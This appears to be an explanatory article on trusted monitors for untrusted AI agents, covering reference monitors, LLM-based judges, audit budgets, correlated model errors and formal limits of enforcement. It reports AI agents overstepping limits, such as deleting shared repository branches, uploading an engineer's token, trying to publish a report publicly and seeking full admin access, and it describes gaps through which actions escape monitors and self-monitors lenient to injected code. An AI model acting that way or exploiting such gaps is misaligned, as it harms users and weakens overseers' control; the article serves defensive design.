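# Trusted monitors for untrusted AI models: deterministic software checks, LLM-based monitors and human review

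## What is a trusted monitor, and what is it for?

A trusted monitor is a component that checks what an AI model proposes to do before the action takes effect. The model being checked, called the *untrusted model*, is usually a large language model (LLM) working as an agent, which means that it uses software tools to run commands, edit files, send email or move money until it has finished its task. It is normally the most capable model available, and nobody assumes that it will behave well. People rely on the monitor to stop actions that should not go ahead, and the monitor does none of the task itself.

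Some monitors are *deterministic checks*, ordinary software that applies an explicit rule to an action without calling a language model. Others are *LLM-based monitors*, in which a language model reads the proposed action and its context, then returns a verdict or a suspicion score. This model is often weaker or better understood than the one it monitors. It is called a *trusted model* because its operators have judged it safe enough to rely on. The *policy* specifies which actions may go ahead.

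Here, as in computer security, a "trusted" component is one whose failure would break the protection, whether or not it deserves that trust. A model is "untrusted" if the safety of the system must not depend on its good behaviour. The term doesn't imply that the model is hostile. In AI research, this arrangement comes from Greenblatt and colleagues. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes it as a trusted monitor, with a threshold and a budget, set over an untrusted model.

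### Why use a model that nobody fully trusts

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that the freedom to act that makes capable agents useful also makes them risky. An agent that can run any command on a computer can automate long pieces of work, but it can also leak private data or download and run malicious programs. It might do so because its own aims have gone wrong (misalignment), or because it follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file (prompt injection).

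Most of the incidents on record are more ordinary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of mishaps with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In one case the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In another it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third it tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the agent understood the goal but went further than the user would have approved. The company lists three other causes of dangerous actions: honest mistakes about how far an action's effects reach, prompt injection, and a misaligned model pursuing its own goal. It reported that it did not see this kind of misalignment in practice, though it tests every model for it.

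In all four cases, the defence is to block the action. A monitor can therefore be useful before anyone knows whether a model would misbehave, or why.

Other ways to deal with the risk have drawbacks. An organisation could give all the work to a weaker model that it trusts, but that model would be less capable. It could shut the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, but Anthropic found that every new capability then needs configuring and that any task requiring network access breaks the isolation. Or it could ask a person to approve each action. Claude Code worked that way by default for a long time, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness, though Anthropic reads it as a sign that many people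 click through by reflex. Either way, a person who must answer dozens or hundreds of prompts a day has little attention left for a dangerous one. In August 2026 the company made an automated monitor the default on most of its individual and team plans.

### From proposal to action

The untrusted model acts by issuing a *tool call*, a structured request such as "run this command" or "send this email to this address". Where a monitor is in place, the request does not execute at once. The program that surrounds the model holds it and passes it to the monitor, together with whatever context the designers have chosen to include. Three things can then happen:

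- The monitor allows the action. It executes, the result goes back to the model, and the model proposes its next step.
- The monitor blocks the action. Nothing happens in the outside world, and the model usually receives a refusal and can try another way.
- The monitor sends the action to a person, and it waits until that person decides.

The cycle repeats until the task ends. The full sequence of actions on one task is called the *trajectory*, and some monitors consider the whole trajectory so far when judging each action.

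Claude Code's automatic mode has all three outcomes. File reads and text searches are on a fixed list and run without review. Edits inside the user's project folder also run without review, since people can check them later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services go to an LLM-based monitor, which reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's commentary. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and escalates to the user.

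Anthropic gives three examples of what this caught inside the company. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, one agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand machine instances ("pods") and had queued deletions that would have shut down running training jobs. A third, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a role with full administrative control. Each time, the agent then found a safer approach or checked with the user.

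Google's Chrome browser has a similar arrangement for agents that browse the web. A separate model, isolated from untrusted content, checks the agent's actions. According to Google Cloud, this model receives only the metadata of a proposed action and can block the action if it does not fit the user's goal. SecurityWeek reports that deterministic and model-based checks also cause the browser to ask the user to confirm actions with a large impact before they are taken.

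The timing matters because many actions, such as sending an email, cannot be reversed, and others, such as making a payment, may not be. Ray's definition of a *gate*, his term for the component that decides, requires it to rule on an action before the action takes effect. The option of asking a person matters because a monitor cannot always tell whether an action is authorised. That often depends on where some piece of data came from, which a monitor can only estimate, and on what the user wanted, which nobody can write down fully in advance. *Kairos* (2026) concludes that a monitor that can only approve or refuse must err towards refusing legitimate work or towards letting attacks through. Passing the doubtful cases to a person is one way to ease this trade-off, provided there are few enough of them.

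### The reference monitor

Computer security researchers had worked out much of this by the early 1970s. The United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and commissioned a study of how to do it safely. The study's panel worried most about the "malicious user", someone with legitimate access who writes programs to get at data they are not allowed to see. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson explains that the term avoids futile arguments about motives, because the defence does not depend on whether the user is a foreign agent or a disgruntled employee. Calling an AI model untrusted likewise avoids arguments about the model's motives.

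The study's answer was the *reference monitor*. In the first volume, Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, defines it as the idea that every reference by any program to any other program, data or device passes through a check against a list of what that user may do. One can picture the list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson sets three requirements for the hardware and software that carry out the check:

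- It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise the programs it governs could switch it off.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs is exempt, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without that, nobody has a basis for certifying that it works.

A later passage, on certification, adds that nobody must be able to circumvent the check, and modern lists often count this as a fourth requirement. It overlaps with the requirement that the check always be invoked, which mainly rules out exemptions in the system's own design, but its emphasis is on preventing an opponent from finding ways around the check.

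Anderson applied the requirements to a computer of the time, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of a sort. But programs had to call on the operating system for services such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not meet the requirements for a monitor either. It had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

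In *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues applied Anderson's criteria to a range of current defences for AI agents. Rules written into the model's instructions, such as "please stay in this directory", met none of the criteria. The model may not follow the rule, text from an untrusted source enters through the same input and can override it, and its effect depends on a neural network that nobody can fully inspect. Only a check outside the model can resist both bypassing and tampering, but placing it there does not guarantee that it will. Li and colleagues found that three widely used coding agents enforced file restrictions in individual tools, so the restrictions did not cover every route to the same file.

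The last requirement, that people can analyse and test the mechanism completely, is a problem for LLM-based monitors. Li and colleagues gave only partial marks to any defence whose correctness depends on a model, while a sandbox or a formal policy engine could get full marks. An LLM-based monitor therefore occupies the position of a reference monitor without providing the same assurance, and confidence in it has to come from something other than a complete analysis.

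Even small, simple checks depend on other components. Sistla and colleagues built *Tether*, a reference monitor for agents that run shell commands. They assume an attacker who knows the full policy and can make the agent issue any command. Tether relies on a *trusted computing base*, meaning all the components whose failure would break the protection. If an attacker compromises any of them, the protection fails, however good the policy's rules are. They include the core of the operating system, the layer that records what each command does, the network proxy, and the software that runs and verifies the policy.

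### An assistant with three rules

Ray uses a small example that shows where software is enough and where it is not. An assistant acts for a user through two tools, one that sends an email with a given body to a given recipient and one that transfers an amount of money to a recipient. The policy has three rules:

- **The privacy rule:** never send an email containing personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
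- **The cap rule:** never let the total transferred to any one recipient in a day exceed a fixed cap.
- **The revocation rule:** once the user has revoked access, send nothing further.

The cap rule is arithmetic. The monitor keeps one running total for each recipient and each day, and when the assistant proposes a transfer it tests whether

spent so far + proposed amount ≤ cap.

Suppose the daily cap is £500 and the assistant has already sent a supplier £300 today. The monitor allows a transfer of £150, which brings the total to £450. A further £100 would bring it to £550, so the monitor blocks that transfer and the total stays at £450. The total resets to zero tomorrow. The revocation rule is simpler. The monitor stores a yes-or-no value, changes it when the user withdraws access, and from then on refuses every action that would send anything.

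The software gives the right answer on both rules every time, as long as its inputs are right. The day has to come from a clock that the assistant cannot alter, the news of the revocation has to arrive, and the recipient has to be who the record says. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for writing such policies, warns that a compromised directory can return the wrong address for a recipient even when the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly.

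The software also enforces only the rule as written. Because the cap applies per recipient, an assistant can send £500 to each of five recipients, £2,500 in total, without breaking it. If the user also wanted to limit the total, someone needed to add that limit to the policy. As *Agenra* notes, a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from the policy.

The privacy rule has two parts. Software can look up whether the recipient is on the approved list, and this check is as exact as the one for the cap. Checking whether the body contains personal data requires understanding what the email means. Software can search for strings that look like a card number or a telephone number, but it would miss the sentence "the man who used to run the bakery on our street has started chemotherapy", which identifies a person and discloses his health. It might also flag a sixteen-digit order reference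 that contains no personal data. Someone or something therefore has to read the email and judge it. Ray calls this a *judge*, which approximates the true answer and is sometimes wrong.

### Thresholds, errors and the audit budget

A judge of this kind typically returns a score, say from 0 for clearly harmless to 1 for clearly harmful. The *threshold* is the score at or above which the system blocks the action or sends it to a person. Two kinds of error follow. The *miss rate* is the share of harmful actions that the monitor lets through, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless actions that it flags or blocks. (*Recall*, a common term in the literature, is one minus the miss rate.) With *s* for the score and *θ* for the threshold,

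miss rate = P(*s* < *θ* | the action is harmful)

false-alarm rate = P(*s* ≥ *θ* | the action is harmless).

Raising the threshold flags fewer actions, both harmful and harmless, so false alarms fall and misses rise. To see the size of the effect, suppose that in one week the assistant proposes 1,010 emails to people who aren't on the approved list, of which 10 contain personal data and 1,000 do not.

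| Threshold | Harmful emails flagged | Harmless emails flagged | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 1,000 | 30% | 1% | 17 |
| 0.5 | 9 of 10 | 100 of 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 109 |

The two rates have different denominators. At the lower threshold, the false-alarm rate is only 10%, but more than nine in ten flagged emails are harmless because harmless emails are so much more common than harmful ones.

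Both rates also describe single actions, but the damage may come from a whole trajectory. Suppose a task contains five harmful emails, any one of which would do the damage, and the monitor has an independent 10% chance of missing each. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real errors are rarely independent, since a monitor that misreads one email may well misread similar ones.

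The *audit budget* is the number of cases that people can review in a given period. If the user's office has time to read 20 emails a week, the higher threshold fits the budget. The reviewers see all 17 flagged emails, stop seven leaks and miss three. The lower threshold would flag nine of the ten leaks but also a hundred harmless emails. The reviewers could read only 20 of those 109 emails, and the other 89 would have to wait, stay blocked or go out unread.

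## What grounds are there for trusting a monitor?

A system relies on its trusted monitor whether or not the monitor is *trustworthy*, or deserving of that reliance. People can read the code of ordinary software and sometimes prove things about it, but the reasons for trusting a language model have to come from its behavior, capabilities and past performance.

### Grounds for trusting software

One ground for trusting a monitor, given by Anderson, is that the program is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The strongest ground is a formal proof, a chain of logical steps that a computer has checked. It shows that a property holds for every possible input.

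Tether, the policy engine that Sistla and colleagues published from Google DeepMind in November 2026, has proofs of this kind. Its policies are written in Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof checker. The team proved, for example, that no permissive rule can override a policy that the author has marked as required, and that a refused action leaves the monitor's own records unchanged. These results hold for every policy in the language. But the proofs cover only the rules, which sit inside a larger machine. Tether's trusted computing base has seven main parts:

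| Component | What it has to get right |
|---|---|
| Operating-system kernel | Keep the agent's programs away from the monitor |
| System-call tracer | Record what each command asks the operating system to do |
| File overlay | Hold changes to files apart from the real disk until the verdict |
| Network proxy | Hold outgoing requests until the verdict |
| Action inference | Translate the recorded calls into actions that the policy covers, such as "copy" or "upload" |
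| Lean proof checker | Accept only valid proofs |
| Lean compiler and runtime | Run the policy as its author wrote it |

Sistla and colleagues assume that the kernel is sound and the sandbox holds. The kernel is Linux, which is far larger than the operating system Anderson thought too big to analyse in 1972. Researchers have proved the correctness of one complete kernel, seL4, but it is small.

The action inference has no proof either, so even a monitor built around proofs depends partly on tests. If the inference missed one of the many ways to copy a file, the monitor could treat a secret as public and let it out. The team therefore tested the inference on randomly generated chains of file operations whose correct translations they knew. They carried out each chain with randomly chosen commands and compared the monitor's verdict with the correct one.

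### Grounds for trusting a model

A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read as a set of rules. Nobody can fully vet the training data either, because there is too much to read and no reliable way to tell what a model will learn from a given text. That leaves three kinds of evidence for trusting a model as a monitor.

Behavioural tests are the most direct grounds for trusting a monitor. Testers show the monitor a set of actions they already know to be harmful or harmless and count its mistakes. The results apply to cases like those in the test, but an agent at work may produce different ones.

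A model's limited capability is an indirect reason to trust it as a monitor. A model that cannot finish a long task without help probably cannot pursue a hidden plan through months of testing, so its aims matter less. This argument covers only deliberate misbehaviour, because a weak model can still make mistakes and a planted instruction can still mislead it.

A record of use shows how the monitor performs on real work. The record is incomplete, though, because people complain about false alarms but many misses go unnoticed. It also describes performance against past agents, so part of it stops applying when an operator replaces the untrusted model with a more capable one.

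Tests and experience also reveal little about rare failures. A thousand clean tests are weak evidence against a fault that appears once in a million cases. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. Most uses of a monitor require much less reliability than flight control does, so testing can still support a modest claim, such as a miss rate below a few per cent on a stated kind of case.

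### Which model should do the watching?

A weaker or older model is in some ways a safer monitor because people have had longer to test it and it is less able to carry out a plan of its own. But it may also miss more. If an agent is rewriting the access rules for a company's database, for example, the monitor may fail to see that a two-line change opens the salary records to every employee.

The strongest model available would be more likely to detect it, but that model may be the agent itself or a closely related model with much the same training. The misunderstanding that led the agent to write the change could then lead the monitor to approve it. The operator could instead consult several models from different developers. This adds cost and delay to every action, and it helps only to the extent that the models make mistakes on different cases.

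The choice therefore depends heavily on how much the errors of different models overlap. Researchers have measured such overlap, first in programs written by people and more recently in language models.

### Independent programs that failed together

In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a direct test of that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

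Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar reflections whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They had instructions not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

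Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. This happened on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults appeared at both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. In one task the program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people working separately make mistakes in the same parts.

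Knight and Leveson had tested one small problem, and they concluded only that the reliability of N-version programming may be lower than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that the method fails. Its supporters attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of them had misdescribed it.

Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of these produced a program that passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common fault was again geometrical. Many programs computed the circle that passes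 through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. This fault appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and two sound partners can always outvote it. Voting did not remove the widely shared fault, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases. A second opinion therefore protects well against a mistake peculiar to one model but poorly against one that many models share.

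Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected programs from twelve models for 224 problems and calculated how much a majority vote would gain if the programs failed independently. Actual votes among five programs achieved 44% of that gain, raising the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91. When all the programs came from one model, votes achieved less than 30% of the gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

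### Errors that language models share

A monitor answers questions about an action and does not write the program, so studies of question answering are closer to its work. The largest, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

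Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because a tempting wrong option attracts anyone who does not know the answer. This makes it harder to explain why models from the same company shared more errors, and why more accurate models did too, even when they had different makers and designs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. Their measure is

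similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two unrelated models with those accuracies would show. A score of zero means no more agreement than that. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes.

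How much a panel of models loses in this way is the subject of Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer and converted the overlap in the models' errors into a number of effective votes:

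effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, *r* is 0 and nine judges count as nine. If they are identical, *r* is 1 and the nine count as one. The measured correlation was 0.39, which gives about 2.2 votes. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of the items, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel as a whole did no better than its best member.

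Many of these items are ambiguous, and some of the models' "errors" are defensible readings. Ambiguity cannot be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Choosing models from different families barely helped, since errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nogueira and colleagues did find a benefit in mixing models, but they compared mixtures with repeated attempts by a single model, while Kohli compared them with different models from one developer.

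Language models also make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human figures come from other research, and some correlation is unavoidable because an event that nobody expected makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the gap is still wide.

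### Judges that favour their own kind

Shared mistakes are one way in which a monitor can resemble the agent too closely. Another is leniency towards work that resembles its own.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked a smaller Qwen model as correct on 71% of questions and a Llama model on 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being marked. They could not show that similarity caused the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

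Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, isolated the family effect more cleanly. Judges from four families of open models made 9,312 comparisons between pairs of answers, and no judge assessed its own answers. A judge may favour its family's answers because they are better, so the researchers held the candidate model fixed and tested whether it won more support from the judge in its own family than from the other judges. It did in all four families, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity seems to explain much of this. Each judge could predict text from its own family more easily, and adjusting for that reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

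The effect is modest compared with that of answer order on the same judges. When Awuni and colleagues reversed the order of the two answers, the verdict changed in 55% of pairs. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, also provides evidence against a general family effect. It uses leading models to decide whether a response is acceptable, and a check found no strong tendency for them to judge their own families more leniently. That task is closer to a monitor's than choosing between two answers is, and a written standard may leave less room for taste.

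A second model can check the first one's verdict, but the choice of checker matters. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), nine models answered factual questions that came with misleading cues, such as an appeal to authority or a statement of what the user would like to hear. A checker from the same family as the answering model corrected only a fraction of the resulting errors. Checkers from other families did better, but which one did best depended on the cue.

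The monitor most closely related to an agent is the agent itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate the safety or correctness of actions such as code changes. A model either saw the action in a fresh conversation, as material from the user, or rated it just after producing it, in the same reply or the next one. Models judged their own recent actions more favourably, and in one setting they became five times more likely to approve a code change that followed a planted instruction. The effect depended on the code appearing in the model's own earlier turn, and telling a model that it had written the code made little difference.

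Khullar and colleagues measured how often a model rated a correct code change above a faulty one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score was 0.99 when the model rated its own change in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when it did so in the next turn, and 0.89 in the same reply. With code from another model, the score stayed at 0.99 in all formats. A developer who tests a self-monitor on a fixed set of examples, as is common, would therefore miss the problem. The tasks were short and simple, so the size of the effect in long sessions is unknown.

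### What this means for the choice

The easiest precaution is to run the monitor in a separate conversation from the agent, even when both are the same model. This removes most of the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found, but not the mistakes both copies share.

The finding that models' errors converge as they improve gives some support for using a weaker monitor. An older model from another developer will probably share fewer of a leading agent's mistakes than another leading model would. However, Kim and colleagues found that when a model's own answers serve as the answer key, it overrates weaker models, because it counts shared mistakes as correct, and underrates stronger ones, because it marks them down where they are right and it is wrong. A weak monitor may often underrate a stronger agent in this way, and block good work that it cannot evaluate correctly.

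A monitor can draw on more than an answer key, and checking work is sometimes easier than doing it. The ability it needs also depends on the question. A modest model can probably tell whether an email mentions somebody's illness, but judging a change to a database's access rules may take a model about as capable as the one that wrote the change. An operator can therefore use a weaker model to check the email and pay for a stronger one, in a fresh conversation, to check the access rules.

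The evidence supports adding a second monitor model from a different developer much more strongly than adding a ninth. In Kohli's panel, five judges supplied 90% of the independent information that nine did. Agreement among judges is still weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests.

None of these experiments had a weaker model monitor a more capable agent, and they mostly measured honest mistakes. Overlap in such mistakes is directly relevant when the agent and the monitor misread the same instruction. It is less relevant to deliberate harm, where the agent has made no mistake for the monitor to share. Kohli also warns that correlations may differ in tasks such as code review. Kim and colleagues recommend using cases with known answers to measure the error rate for each pairing of judge and judged. A monitor's error rate would therefore need to be measured again whenever the monitor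 or the agent changes.

### The monitor has to see the action

All these grounds concern the quality of the monitor's verdicts, and they provide no assurance about actions that never reach the monitor. Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked therefore applies equally to a rule proved correct and to the best available model.

Gaps in monitoring can arise in ordinary ways. In Tether, the tracer stops when a command finishes, so it would not trace what a program left running in the background did next. Sistla and colleagues note that a policy can block such programs. A system may also let an action through when the monitor is slow to answer. If file searches are exempt from review, the code that recognises a file search becomes part of the trusted computing base. In October 2026, outside testers reported gaps in the system that one AI developer used to monitor its own agents.

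A miss rate therefore can't tell us what share of harmful actions a monitor stops unless we also know what share reaches it. If 80% of harmful actions reach the monitor and it misses 5% of those, it stops 0.80 × 0.95, or 76%, of all harmful actions. The other 24% go through, most of them unchecked.

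## What can a deterministic check enforce, and how?

For the actions that reach it, a deterministic check can guarantee that some rules are never broken, but it cannot do this for every rule. Some rules depend on facts the software cannot establish. The email assistant's privacy rule, for example, depends on what a message means. Other rules depend on what happens after the monitor has to decide, so better software would not help.

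### Safety properties and bad prefixes

A *prefix* is the part of a trajectory from the first action up to some point. A prefix is *bad* if it breaks the policy and nothing that follows could repair the breach. Under the revocation rule, "the user revokes access, then the assistant sends an email" is a bad prefix, because no later action can unsend the email.

A policy is a *safety property* if every trajectory that violates it has a bad prefix. For the formal version, let P be the set of trajectories that the policy allows, and let every trajectory run on forever, with "do nothing" repeated once the task is over. P is a safety property if, for every trajectory x = x₁x₂x₃… outside P, there is a number n such that

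x₁x₂…xₙy ∉ P for every continuation y.

Whether a rule is a safety property does not depend on how much harm a violation does. "Never send email on a Sunday" is a safety property, for example. All three of the email assistant's rules are too, including the privacy rule, because a leak happens at a definite moment even if software fails to recognise it.

Rules that require something to happen eventually, such as "every payment is eventually confirmed", are called *liveness* properties. The payment rule is not a safety property, because no prefix can show that it has been broken. A payment still unconfirmed after a year may be confirmed the next day.

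### Why a monitor is limited to safety properties

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor observes only one run, so it cannot enforce a policy that depends on comparing several. It also cannot observe future steps, so it has to stop a run that breaks the policy now, even if a later step would have corrected the violation. And it must act after a finite number of steps. Schneider proved that any policy enforceable under these conditions is a safety property.

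A monitor that observes only the actual run cannot control information flow exactly, because whether a secret influenced an email depends on what the email would have said if the secret had been different. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak, such as "send nothing after reading a secret file", but this will also block some harmless emails.

Schneider's analysis also implies that several monitors running side by side enforce all of their policies. An operator can therefore add a spending cap without reworking the rule on revocation.

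However, not every safety property is enforceable. Suppose the payment rule gets a deadline, so that every payment must be confirmed within 24 hours. A payment followed by 24 hours without a confirmation is now a bad prefix, so the rule is a safety property. But a monitor cannot enforce it, because the violation happens through the passing of time, which the monitor cannot prevent.

Schneider pointed out this problem, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) accounted for it in the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. One example policy forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this by refusing logins, even though it controls neither the failure nor the clock. Another policy requires the system to answer every request within three time units, which no monitor can enforce.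 An AI agent's surroundings are full of events that a monitor can only observe, such as incoming email and other people's edits to a shared file.

### Actions that nobody can take back

Stopping the whole program is a drastic response. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can also hold an action back and release it later, or insert an action of their own. They required such a monitor to be *sound*, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and *transparent*, meaning that it preserves any run that already obeys the policy. These monitors can enforce some policies that are not safety properties, such as the payment rule. The monitor holds each payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releases both.

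This works only if the payment can wait. If the confirmation comes from a supplier who has received the money, holding the payment means that the confirmation never arrives. Ray therefore analysed a gate that rules on each action before it takes effect and cannot recall it afterwards. For any policy P that allows at least one trajectory, he proved that

P is enforceable ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[*T*; Π].

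"Enforceable" here means that some deterministic gate of the stated kind is both sound and transparent for P. Good(P) is the set of finite sequences of actions that contain no bad prefix. RA stands for *register automaton*, a finite-state machine that can also store data values and keep counters. *T* is the set of tests it may apply to those values and counters, such as "is this total at most 500?", and Π is a set of answers it receives from outside, such as whether an email contains personal data. The gate can enforce exactly those safety properties for which such a machine can distinguish good prefixes from bad ones.

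One half of the proof constructs the gate, which runs the machine alongside the agent and blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix. The gate is sound because every trajectory that violates a safety property has a bad prefix, and it is transparent because a compliant trajectory never has one.

Conversely, a sound and transparent gate can enforce only safety properties. Suppose such a gate enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Then some forbidden trajectory has no bad prefix, meaning that at every point it could still continue in an allowed way. Transparency therefore forces the gate to let each action through. The gate lets through the entire forbidden trajectory, which contradicts soundness. So the policy must be a safety property, and the gate, run until its first refusal, is a machine that recognises the good prefixes.

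The payment rule shows the contradiction in a single step. If the gate blocks the agent's first proposed payment, it may interfere with an agent that was going to obtain the confirmation. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the money has already been sent. Ray shows that replacing the payment with another action or deciding at random does not solve the problem.

A designer can often settle for a stricter rule that is a safety property, such as "make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". This rule limits exposure to one unconfirmed payment at a time, but it doesn't ensure that any confirmation arrives. In Schneider's similar example, a monitor can forbid a seller to do anything except deliver once a customer has paid, but the seller can still comply by doing nothing.

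Safety properties therefore don't require the work to get done. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one in which a check blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, they tended to try another unsafe route. This is a single study of agents that handle transactions, and the reviewers give it a low certainty rating.

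Ray's theorem also assumes that the outside answers in Π are correct. The machine for the privacy rule is trivial, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the answer about personal data.

### The daily cap as an automaton

The automaton for the cap rule keeps a counter, *s*(*k*, *d*), of the amount sent so far to each recipient *k* on each day *d*. It allows a further transfer of *v* to *k* on day *d* only if *s*(*k*, *d*) + *v* ≤ 500, and then adds *v* to the counter.

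Here are five transfers to two suppliers, Ahmed and Baker, with a cap of £500:

| Day | Proposed transfer | Counter before | Test | Verdict | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £300 to Ahmed | 0 | 300 ≤ 500 | Allow | 300 |
| Monday | £450 to Baker | 0 | 450 ≤ 500 | Allow | 450 |
| Monday | £250 to Ahmed | 300 | 550 > 500 | Block | 300 |
| Monday | £200 to Ahmed | 300 | 500 ≤ 500 | Allow | 500 |
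| Tuesday | £250 to Ahmed | 0 | 250 ≤ 500 | Allow | 250 |

The transfer in the third row would have completed a bad prefix, so the gate refuses it and continues checking later actions. Because a refused transfer does not count towards the total, the smaller transfer in the next row goes through and brings the total exactly to the cap. On Tuesday the automaton starts a new counter for Ahmed, so it never has to reset or reduce an old one.

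The number of recipients has no fixed limit, but it hardly affects the time a decision takes. Ray stores the counters in a sorted structure, where search time grows with the logarithm of the number of counters, so finding one among a million takes about twenty comparisons.

The same pattern can close the gap in the assistant's policy that let it send £500 to each of five people. A second set of counters, one per day across all recipients, would cap the daily total.

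### Checking the rules themselves

A policy can contain a mistake that nobody notices while it runs. For example, someone might type "and" instead of "or" in a rule, so that it blocks a transfer when the day's total is below £100 and above £500. No total satisfies both conditions, so the rule never blocks anything. It would be useful to have a program that reads any set of rules and reports whether those rules could ever forbid an action.

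Ray proved that no program can do this for every rule set if the rule language includes two counters that can be raised by one, lowered by one and tested for zero. The proof uses a *two-counter machine*, a computer whose program can only perform these three operations. Such a machine can still carry out any computation, and no general method can determine whether a given program for it will ever halt.

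For any such program, Ray constructs a rule set that runs one of the program's instructions each time the agent acts, and forbids an action only when the program reaches its halt instruction. The rule set therefore forbids something if and only if the program halts. A tool that could always answer the question about rules would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

These rules are still easy to run, since the monitor takes one step per action, but no general method can predict whether they will ever matter.

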